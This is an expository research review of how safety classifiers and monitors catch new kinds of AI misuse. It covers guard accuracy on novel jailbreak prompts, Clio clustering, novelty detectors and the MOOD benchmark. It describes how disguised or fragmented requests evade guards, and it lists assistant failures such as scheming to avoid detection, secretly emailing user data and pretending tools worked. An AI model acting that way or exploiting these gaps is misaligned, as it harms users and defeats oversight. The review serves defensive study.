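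Young reports both accuracy scores for nine of the models. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest gap, 57.2 percentage points, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the smallest, 6.5 points. The first two columns of figures below are Young's, and the last two are calculated from the reported accuracies and the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The calculated figures are ranges because Young does not say how each model did on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

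| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. Young suggests that guards may have trained on the public prompts or adapted too closely to their style, but concedes that the test cannot prove either explanation.

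For LlamaGuard-3-8B, almost all of the 26-point gap comes from the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but 7% of the new one. This guard passes nearly everything, so its accuracy falls when there are fewer harmless prompts, even though it catches about the same share of harmful ones in both sets. Granite Guardian has the smallest gap, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

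The new prompts were also unusually hard. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledges that they may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Some have a plausible legitimate purpose, so the right label depends on the user's intent. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, but that is much too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

LEG's removed topics came from the same dataset as its training prompts, whereas Young's prompts mostly disguised familiar harms. The two studies used different guards, but their results suggest that a new topic in a familiar style may be easier to catch than a familiar harm in a new style. Requests that are new in both topic and style could be even harder to catch.

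### Somebody has to notice first

Even when a guard flags a new family of harmful requests outright, the operator may not learn that the family is new. LEG's only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", and a guard with more categories could assign the requests to an existing one. The guard would protect users from the harm, but nobody would discover the new family without reading the flagged requests.

If the guard passes the family, fast patches help only after somebody has noticed it. Suppose users send ten requests from a new family each day and the guard misses them all. The total it misses before the fix is

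10 × (days to notice + days to patch).

If noticing takes 60 days and retraining takes 14, the guard misses 740 requests. Cutting the 14 days to four hours lowers the total by 19%, to about 602. Halving the time to notice, with the 14 days unchanged, lowers it to 440.

Paid testers can help find new forms of attack sooner. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their first system and paid out $95,000, but they gave the testers ten fixed questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such testing can reveal new ways of asking about those weapons, but it is unlikely to reveal a kind of harm that the questions don't cover.

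Abstention could complement quick updates if it sends even one request from a new harmful family to a reviewer who recognises the harm. Developers could then use that request to write a rule or generate training examples. The first discovery is more valuable the faster and more broadly they can do this, whether it comes from abstention or another method.

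## The case for searching groups of requests

A new kind of harmful request may be easier to discover by looking at many requests than at one. A reviewer would approve a single request for search-engine keywords about a product, but hundreds of them about the same product, from accounts with no visible connection, suggest a spam operation. People who favour searching groups argue that novelty is a property of the group, so they search logs for such patterns. Anthropic calls this "bottom-up discovery" and contrasts it with methods such as red teaming (paid or in-house attacks on a system), which "rely on knowing what to look for in advance".

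### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model summarises what the user asked for in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means places k centres among the summaries and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It tries to keep the squared distances to the centres small.
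4. A larger language model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description. It also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy.
5. Analysts browse the clusters on a map or a tree. They can colour them by size, growth or safety classifier scores.

At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Each topic had roughly 1,000 conversations, and they gave Clio the list of topics. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations to the correct one of 20 topics, and 84% of 19,488 concerning conversations to the correct one of 18. The results show that Clio sorts common topics well, but they don't show whether it would find a rare topic that nobody had listed.

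Without the list, most of Clio's clusters were sensible, but a large share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". A new harm family could easily be missed under a title like that.

### How small a family can be

To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic has not published the minimums, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example. At that minimum, a family that makes up one request in 100,000 would appear only in samples of about 5 million conversations or more, even if Clio put the whole family in one cluster. Anthropic's safety team drops the minimums for its own runs and can trace the results back to accounts, so the minimums mostly affect other researchers and the public.

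Clustering can also hide a small family from the safety team. K-means assigns every request to a cluster, with no reject option, and places centres to minimise the total squared distance between requests and their assigned centres. Suppose a family lies five standard deviations from the middle of 1,000 normally distributed ordinary requests, and k-means can add one more centre. Placing it at the family reduces the total more than splitting the ordinary requests in half only if the family has at least about 26 members. A smaller family stays in the ordinary cluster. Clio instructs its naming model to choose a title that reflects most of a cluster's members, so the title may not mention the family.

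More clusters would help, but analysts would have more titles to read. Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of clusters, k, secret because someone who knew it could work out how much coordinated activity can go on without forming its own cluster. They also concede that Clio is "not useful" for rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

A team can make a family less rare by searching only one subject. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations about politics or voting, and ran Clio on those. If a subject makes up 1% of traffic and contains the whole family, searching only that subject raises the family's share a hundredfold. But the team has to guess the right subject. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its policy already banned.

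### What Clio has found

The best evidence for group search is a set of abuse networks that Anthropic found with Clio. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, so even a perfect classifier of single conversations would have flagged none of them. In another, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led Anthropic to accounts that were reselling access to its models. All three cases involved a lot of traffic, so they are weak evidence that group search can find families with only a few requests.

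Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but a low share of flagged conversations contained content that the classifiers were missing, such as translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations.

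This works for harms that Claude recognises from a single conversation. If Claude rates a new family as harmless, the cluster's average rating will not stand out. A family that makes up one request in 100,000 would also contribute only about five conversations to the sample.

Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Annamalai and colleagues report that a pilot in August 2026 let outside researchers run studies with it. Much of the published work has described ordinary use. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorted conversations into an existing list of occupational tasks rather than looking for new categories. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined 249,834 conversations along 17 dimensions, including politeness and friction between user and model. Safety teams could use several dimensions too. For example, grouping requests by prompting style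 might bring together related requests on different topics.

Several other AI companies have built similar systems. Annamalai and colleagues showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker can plant conversations that make its summaries leak another user's private information. They favour formal privacy guarantees, which the URANIA system provides. But a guarantee that limits how much any one user can affect the results also limits what the results can reveal about a family with very few users.

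### Finding one example of each rare class

Rare-category detection relies on a person's judgement much earlier in the search. It aims to show an expert at least one example of every class in a large unlabelled collection, using as few labels as possible. *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) gives the example of an astronomer with a huge set of sky images. About 0.1% of the objects are anomalies, and 99% of those are boring ones, such as satellite trails.

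Pelleg and Moore's program fits a statistical model that divides the data into groups, then shows the expert a small batch of records. The expert labels them and can create new classes. The program refits the model with these labels and chooses the next batch. Pelleg and Moore count how many labels it takes before the expert has seen every class, assuming that an expert can recognise a whole class from one or a few members.

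They compared several ways of choosing records. On simulated data, picking the most ambiguous records, which resembles abstaining on low confidence, did worse than picking at random. Ambiguous records lie between groups already in the model, so they rarely belong to an undiscovered one. Picking the least likely records, which resembles distance rejection, often failed too, because a small class can lie in a fairly ordinary region of the data. Their own method, Interleave, picks from each group the records that belong to it but fit it worst.

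With Interleave, an expert would have had to label only 250 objects in a sky survey of 1.4 million to find one from a class with 24 members. Random choice would take about 58,000 labels on average. The comparison is a reason to doubt that ambiguity alone will reveal new harms. It is not decisive, because on one real dataset, choosing a mixture of ambiguous and unlikely records worked better than choosing either kind alone, and as well as Interleave.

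He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, look for places where the data suddenly become denser. For one rare class with a known share p of n records, their method works as follows:

1. Find the smallest ball around any record that reaches its K nearest neighbours, where K = np is the expected size of the rare class.
2. Draw a ball of that radius around every record and count the records inside.
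3. Score each record by how far its count exceeds the lowest count among its neighbours.
4. Ask the expert about the record with the highest score. If it is not from the rare class, compare counts over a wider neighbourhood and try again.

The table shows how many labels each method needed to find at least one example of every class.

| Data | He and Carbonell | Interleave | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
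| Artificial, 1,000 common and 10 rare records | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Artificial, one common and four rare classes | 5 | 1,190 | 83 |
| Abalone measurements, 20 classes | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle data, 7 classes | 87 | 140 | 512 |

Interleave did far worse than random choice in the second row, probably because its model treated the rare classes as part of the common one.

He and Carbonell's method requires the number of classes and a rough estimate of each one's share of the data. Errors of up to 20% in those shares made little difference, but a safety team would not know whether a new family existed. The method also assumes that a rare class forms a tight cluster against a smooth background.

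Their proof requires a very large collection. One of its conditions is that n must be at least about

ln(3/δ) / (2p²),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For a family that makes up one request in 100,000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 20 billion requests. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the method worked on 4,515 shuttle records where the formula asks for about 1.2 million. Still, neither experiment on real data had a class rarer than about one record in 800.

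Later work applied the idea to images. *Active Data Discovery* (Kothawade and Ghosh, 2022) reports gains of about 10% to 15% over existing methods on classes that were missing from the initial labelled set. The method in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) searches outward from labelled examples. It recovered about 74% of the examples of a rare concept with about 0.31% of the data labelled. It worked better for compact concepts such as "monster truck" than for scattered ones such as "meal". A harm family whose members share a purpose but little wording may also be scattered, and so harder to find this way.

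### When a cluster suddenly grows

A new family may also show up as a rise in traffic. Clio lets analysts see how clusters change over time, so a team could set an alarm for unusual growth.

Suppose a cluster averages 5 requests a day and one day receives 15. If requests arrive independently at a steady rate, the daily count N follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a count at least this high is

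P(N ≥ 15) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁵ 5ʲ / j!, with j running from 0 to 14,

which is about 0.0002. For one cluster, that would be strong evidence of a change. But a team that watches 10,000 such clusters should expect about two false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 18 requests cuts this to about one every 18 days, but a family then has to add about 13 requests a day to have an even chance of triggering the alarm on a given day.

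Real traffic is less regular than this because news stories, exams and holidays change what people ask about. If the variance of the daily count is three times its mean, and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution (a common model for irregular counts), the chance of 15 or more rises to about 2.6%. The team would then get about 260 false alarms a day.

The size of the surrounding cluster matters just as much. Ten extra requests a day would triple the traffic of a cluster that averages 5. In a cluster that averages 500, they would be less than half a standard deviation of the daily count, even under the Poisson model. Adding up 30 days of traffic helps, but the total would still be only about 2.4 standard deviations above that cluster's average. With 10,000 clusters, chance alone would produce about 70 increases at least that large.

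### Clustering the abstained cases

Abstention and group search can work together. Instead of reading abstained cases one at a time, a team can cluster them and look for patterns, as Boatas and colleagues suggested for rejected converter readings. The benefit depends on how often the classifier abstains on the new family. If it abstains on a share a of the family and a share A of all traffic, then

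family's share of abstained cases = family's share of traffic × a / A.

Suppose a million requests include 50 from a new family, and the classifier abstains on 20,000 requests, or 2%.

| Family members among abstained cases | Family's share of abstained cases | Compared with all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 40 times as common |
| 1 | 0.005% | Equally common |
| 0 | 0% | Absent |

In the first row, clustering is much easier than in the full traffic. With about 100 requests per cluster, an analyst has 200 titles to read instead of 10,000, and 40 similar requests may be enough to form a cluster. In the second row, only one request remains, which is too few to show a pattern. In the last row, the classifier has passed or flagged the whole family, so no method of clustering the abstained cases can find it. The same would happen to a family that the classifier scores at 0.0005.

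A team that wants to find families of requests that the classifier scores confidently therefore has to search the requests it passed as well. Computing is a minor obstacle, since processing a million conversations would cost about $490 at Clio's 2024 prices. Reading 10,000 cluster titles is harder. Auditing a random sample can reduce the work, but it leaves fewer members of each family to form a cluster.

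### How reported misuse came to light

Threat reports give some evidence of how misuse is discovered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It explains how Anthropic found each of nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion, and each of four weapons-development programmes.

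| Type of misuse | How Anthropic found it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Internal or ongoing investigations | 5 |
| Influence operations | Internal detections | 2 |
| Influence operations | Outside tips | 2 |
| Weapons development | Internal investigations | 4 |

One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, and the other from OpenAI. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to its cases of cyber operations and surveillance.

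"Investigation" is also vague. An investigator might start from a classifier's flag, a search of the logs or an account linked to an earlier case, and Anthropic rarely specifies which. "Internal detections" could mean a classifier or a simpler rule. Anthropic does not credit any of the 13 cases to clustering or to a classifier's uncertainty, but its wording does not rule out either. Earlier announcements are similarly vague. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to mid-September 2025, when Anthropic "detected suspicious activity". Anthropic (2025) credits the cases in its August 2025 threat report to a dedicated investigation team.

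These cases are a selection from one company and leave out misuse that nobody noticed. Most involved harms that Anthropic had already banned. The weapons cases came from investigations into "suspected weapons development", so somebody was already looking for that harm.

Two cases support the argument that examining requests one at a time can miss a pattern. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons split its work so that no single session revealed its purpose. An Iranian developer of surveillance tools broke projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the work came in fragments.

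Clustering by topic might not have helped in those two cases, because it would scatter the fragments among ordinary programming requests. A team would have to group requests by account to see their combined purpose. That can fail when one person uses many accounts. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh used 29 accounts in rotation but kept asking for the same batch of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. Grouping requests by format would probably have brought those accounts together.

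## Does a new kind of harm lower the classifier's confidence?

Clustering abstained cases helps only if the classifier abstains on some examples of a new kind of harm, and people disagree about how often it will. Experiments with photographs, chatbot conversations and malware suggest that a new harm often raises the classifier's score if it resembles a known harm, but otherwise the score often stays low.

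### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network becomes almost certain of its answers far from anything it has seen. A ReLU network replaces negative values with zero at each layer. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a straight-line function of the input. The proof has three steps:

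1. Take almost any input and multiply it by a growing number. Because there are finitely many regions and each one is convex, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. Inside that region, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows steadily with distance.
3. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on these gaps. As they grow, the top probability approaches 1.

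With two classes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives a confidence of 88%. An input three times as far out has a gap of about 6 and a confidence of 99.8%, although the network has no more information about it. Hein and colleagues point out that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option helps, since both rely on the same scores.

The theorem has little bearing on how a guard model treats real requests. A request is a string of words from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can scale it up like a numeric input. Many language models also rescale their internal activations, which stops them from growing without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence on inputs extremely far from the training data.

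Hein and colleagues ran experiments that are more relevant to new harms. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its average confidence on other images. They then trained a second network to be unsure about random noise. Average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on photographs of house numbers, but it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which has photographs similar to CIFAR-10's but of other objects.

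A new family of harmful requests written in ordinary language is more like the CIFAR-100 photographs than like noise. Confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish those photographs from familiar ones. The first network's confidence averaged 94.9% on familiar photographs, and in random pairs of one familiar and one CIFAR-100 photograph, it was more confident about the familiar one 86% of the time.

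### Accuracy and unknown classes

If confidence partly indicates novelty, it might do so better in a more accurate classifier. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found strong support for this in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained image classifiers on some classes and tested how well confidence separated those classes from unknown ones. On small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones was 0.95. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones.

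Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better warning. But calibration on known classes does not guarantee anything about inputs from other classes.

In later experiments, the benefit leveled off. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 novelty detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained on ImageNet by a different method. Among versions up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2%, higher accuracy went with better detection of unfamiliar images (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some training methods that raise accuracy also compress the network's internal features, so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

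The link between a classifier's accuracy and its detection of new classes also depends on how closely those classes resemble the known ones. When *ICONIC-444* (2026) gave a classifier less and less training data, the classifier's accuracy and its detection of unfamiliar images both declined, and detection declined most for images that resembled the known classes. Better training can therefore help a weak classifier detect new classes, but a company cannot assume that each further gain in accuracy will do the same.

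Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns only the features that separate its known classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. Even a distance-based detector that used those features had an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a guard can learn to recognise threats and fraud without learning what makes a lesson pack pirated.

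The same problem appeared in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was tested on pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, it also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and more than 92% of the QNLI pairs. High confidence on SNLI may have been justified, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. The QNLI result is more worrying because QNLI is a different task, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

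Li and colleagues also tested an extra "anything else" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure, another remedy, trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of unfamiliar images on most tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. A guard trained this way might become worse at recognising known harms in new forms.

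### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

To test guard models on new harms, researchers need to know what was in the guards' training data. Commercial guards are trained on so much safety data that outsiders can rarely tell. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of data. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

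The guards learned from 85,164 conversations. A language model wrote replies to existing prompts with different levels of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each reply was. Feng and colleagues then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that they had left out:

- **Jailbreaks:** a user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it, and the assistant complies.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a software function worked when it failed or did not exist.
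- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly takes an action, such as emailing a user's data to someone.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and a wish to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant steers the user towards actions that will harm them.

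Each guard was a pretrained language model with an added layer that scored conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations scored above it, then measured recall on each kind of failure. These are the results for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test set | Guard alone | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
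|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
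| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages also include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, the guard caught an average of 31.3%, and 39.2% with both novelty detectors.

Flagging and abstaining use the same score, so the guard-only column also shows the most that confidence-based abstention could catch if flags and reviews together covered 1% of familiar safe conversations. At that limit, it would catch none of the 1,998 insecure-code examples, because the guard ranked all of them below the top 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Doubling the limit to 2% raised the guard's published average from 38.8% to 44.1%, about as much as adding a novelty detector did at 1%.

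The guard did much better on controlling replies, scheming and sycophancy, whose wording may be closer to that of the harmful replies in its training data. The controlling replies may also be less new to the guard than the other sets. Feng and colleagues used a language model to check the training data for leaks, and it flagged the controlling pattern in 7.8% of the guard's training conversations, compared with at most 2.9% for any other kind of failure. They attribute most of these matches to the checker's mistakes.

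Feng and colleagues took the highest score from five guards, hoping that at least one would react to an unfamiliar conversation, but this did not help. The scores were highly correlated, which is evidence against relying on disagreement between copies of a classifier to expose new harms.

MOOD is only indirect evidence about misuse. Six of its seven new failures are misbehaviour by the assistant, often towards a user who asked for something innocent. Only the jailbreaks involve users who seek harm, and these are mostly disguised requests for known kinds of harm. The guards also read the assistant's replies, which a classifier that screens requests cannot do.

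### How the two detectors work

The perplexity detector measures how surprising a conversation's wording is. Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict safe conversations one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, perplexity would be 2.

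Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can miss a short anomaly. If 990 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and ten have a probability of 0.001, perplexity rises only from 2 to about 2.13. Feng and colleagues found this problem in the conversations about tools, where only a few tokens showed that something was wrong. Perplexity helped more with sycophantic replies, which had surprising words throughout.

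The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's internal activations at the last token. It summarises safe training conversations by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new conversation with activations z is

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, a departure of 5 adds little distance on the first, where it is half a standard deviation, but much more on the second, where it is ten.

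Feng and colleagues combined the signals by adding λ times the novelty score to the guard's score. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures.

Mahalanobis distance worked much better here than when Ganguly and colleagues applied it to general text embeddings, perhaps partly because Feng and colleagues used activations from a model that had already learned to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones. The published average was 44.8% with those activations and 39.4% with activations from the original pretrained model.

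Adding both detectors raised the published average by 5 to 8 percentage points for five of the six models tested. The largest Gemma model gained only 0.4 points, and Feng and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors slightly outperformed a guard from the same family with 32 billion parameters and no detectors, at 36.7% against 36.0%. Novelty detection can therefore improve a guard with little extra compute, but it leaves most of the hardest failures undetected.

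### Harmless conversations that look new

Feng and colleagues also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to test how the detectors would treat unfamiliar but harmless text. The thresholds again allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Method | Harmless Swahili flagged | Published average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 1.1% | 41.2% |
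| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% | 44.8% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 44.8% |

The Mahalanobis version flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili but only 1.8% of the insecure code. A change of language moved the activations much further from the training data than a security hole did. If 1% of harmless traffic were in Swahili, this detector would roughly double the number of false alarms.

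Adding twenty harmless examples removed most of the problem without reducing recall, which is a strong practical argument for novelty detectors. But somebody has to read those examples and confirm that they are harmless, then do the same for each new unfamiliar language, format or topic. If reviewers wrongly clear twenty requests from a new harm family, the detector may start to treat the rest of that family as familiar.

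The "stated uncertainty" version asked a separate instruction-following model how certain it was that the conversation met a set of written principles. This version improved recall less but caused few false alarms on Swahili. But the gain depends on the model. With the smallest Qwen model, adding this signal lowered the published average from 29.3% to 28.3%.

### Training on other kinds of failure

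MOOD's guards may have seen too narrow a range of harm in training. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the new failures to the training data and measuring recall on the others.

They first trained separate guards, each with one added kind of failure. For each test set, they counted the conversations that at least one of the six guards trained on other kinds of failure could catch. They then trained a single guard on all six of those other kinds. If the single guard caught more than the six separate guards combined, the variety itself must have helped, beyond any similarity between two test sets. The last row below is calculated from the others.

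| Failure left out | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
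| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with only some kinds of failure and that developers should not rely on it alone. Their comparison probably understates the benefit, because it allowed the six guards more false alarms than the single guard. Each of the six could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. The single guard could flag only 1% and still did better on average.

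The single guard's average of 51.8% is also well above the 39.2% that the original guard reached with both novelty detectors. Broad training beat the two detectors on this average for all six models. Some of the gain came from the similarity between the two kinds of deception about tools. The single guard still missed 98% of the insecure code. LEG's results were similarly uneven when Islam and Surdeanu removed topics from its training data.

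### Malware that classifiers have not seen

Malware researchers have studied new families for longer. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, describe a system called Transcendent, which quarantines apps when a malware classifier's verdict looks unreliable. It builds on an earlier system, Transcend, and works in three steps:

1. Measure how unusual the app is compared with earlier apps in the class that the classifier predicted.
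2. Calculate the app's credibility, which is the share of those earlier apps that were at least as unusual.
3. Reject the verdict if credibility is below a threshold for that class.

If the classifier calls an app benign and only three of 1,000 earlier benign apps were as unusual, its credibility is 0.3%.

Which new families this can catch depends on how it measures unusualness. For classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes, one option treats apps near the boundary as unusual. A new malware family far from the boundary on the benign side then looks highly typical, just as it would under plain confidence. Measuring distance from the centre of the benign class could catch it. Neither measure helps when new malware has the same recorded features as benign apps, a possibility that Barbero and colleagues acknowledge.

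A classifier trained on benign apps and malware families A and B has no correct label for family C. The system in *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) learns a measure of distance and looks for apps far from the centre of every known class. *CADE* tests this by treating one family as unseen.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested both approaches on a more realistic stream of Android apps. The classifiers started with 67,953 labelled apps from 2021, then received 157,012 more in order of release, up to December 2024. Analysts labelled 400 apps a month for retraining. For each score, Herzog and colleagues measured the share of each month's errors that fell among the 400 apps ranked most uncertain. Choosing 400 apps at random would have caught 11.7% of the errors.

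The last column gives the chance that the classifier was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a correct one, for the first six months of the test and for the last six.

| Uncertainty score | Errors among the top 400 | Ranking of errors, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| DRMD, which learns when to reject | 30.6% | 0.74 to 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, plain confidence | 30.3% | 0.72 to 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 26.7% | 0.71 to 0.61 |
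| CADE, plain confidence | 21.4% | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| CADE, distance from known classes | 18.0% | 0.56 to 0.51 |

All 16 scores tested missed more than two-thirds of the errors, even though reviewers read more than a tenth of all apps. CADE's distance score also did worse than plain confidence on the same verdicts. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as most familiar, 16.8% of verdicts were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. These results count against the assumption that new threats lie far from known examples. Malware authors have good reason to make their apps look ordinary, and people who misuse AI systems may make their requests look ordinary too.

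The errors in this test include false alarms and mistakes on old families, so the figures are not detection rates for new families. The figures also depend on the dataset. Every classifier got worse over time on this stream, but most held steady or improved on two older datasets.

Abstaining lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the 16 scores, because the classifiers withheld correct malware detections as well as errors. That matters less for discovery, since an analyst would still see the withheld apps. With Transcendent, F1 on the remaining apps rose by 6 to 7 percentage points, so rejection can make the automatic verdicts more reliable even when it misses most errors.

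### Questions outside an assistant's scope

Designers of virtual assistants face a similar problem with text. An assistant that handles bank transfers and travel bookings should detect when a customer asks for something it cannot do. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson et al., 2019) introduced a test for this, now known as CLINC150. It covers 150 intents, such as a particular kind of banking request, and includes 1,200 queries that fit none of them. These out-of-scope queries resemble the others in style and often in topic, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising a different source, as it could in many of T3's tests.

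Later researchers made the unknown queries harder to separate. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) removed five of the 15 banking intents from training and treated them as unknown, then did the same for credit cards. This is close to removing one harm family while keeping its neighbours. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) describes tests in which classifiers learn 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and have to recognise the rest as unknown. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses CLINC150, alongside collections of banking queries and programming questions.

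Safety researchers could copy these designs, but good results would not carry over directly to misuse. About 18% of the queries in CLINC150's standard test set are out of scope (1,000 of 5,500), whereas a new harm family may be a tiny share of traffic.

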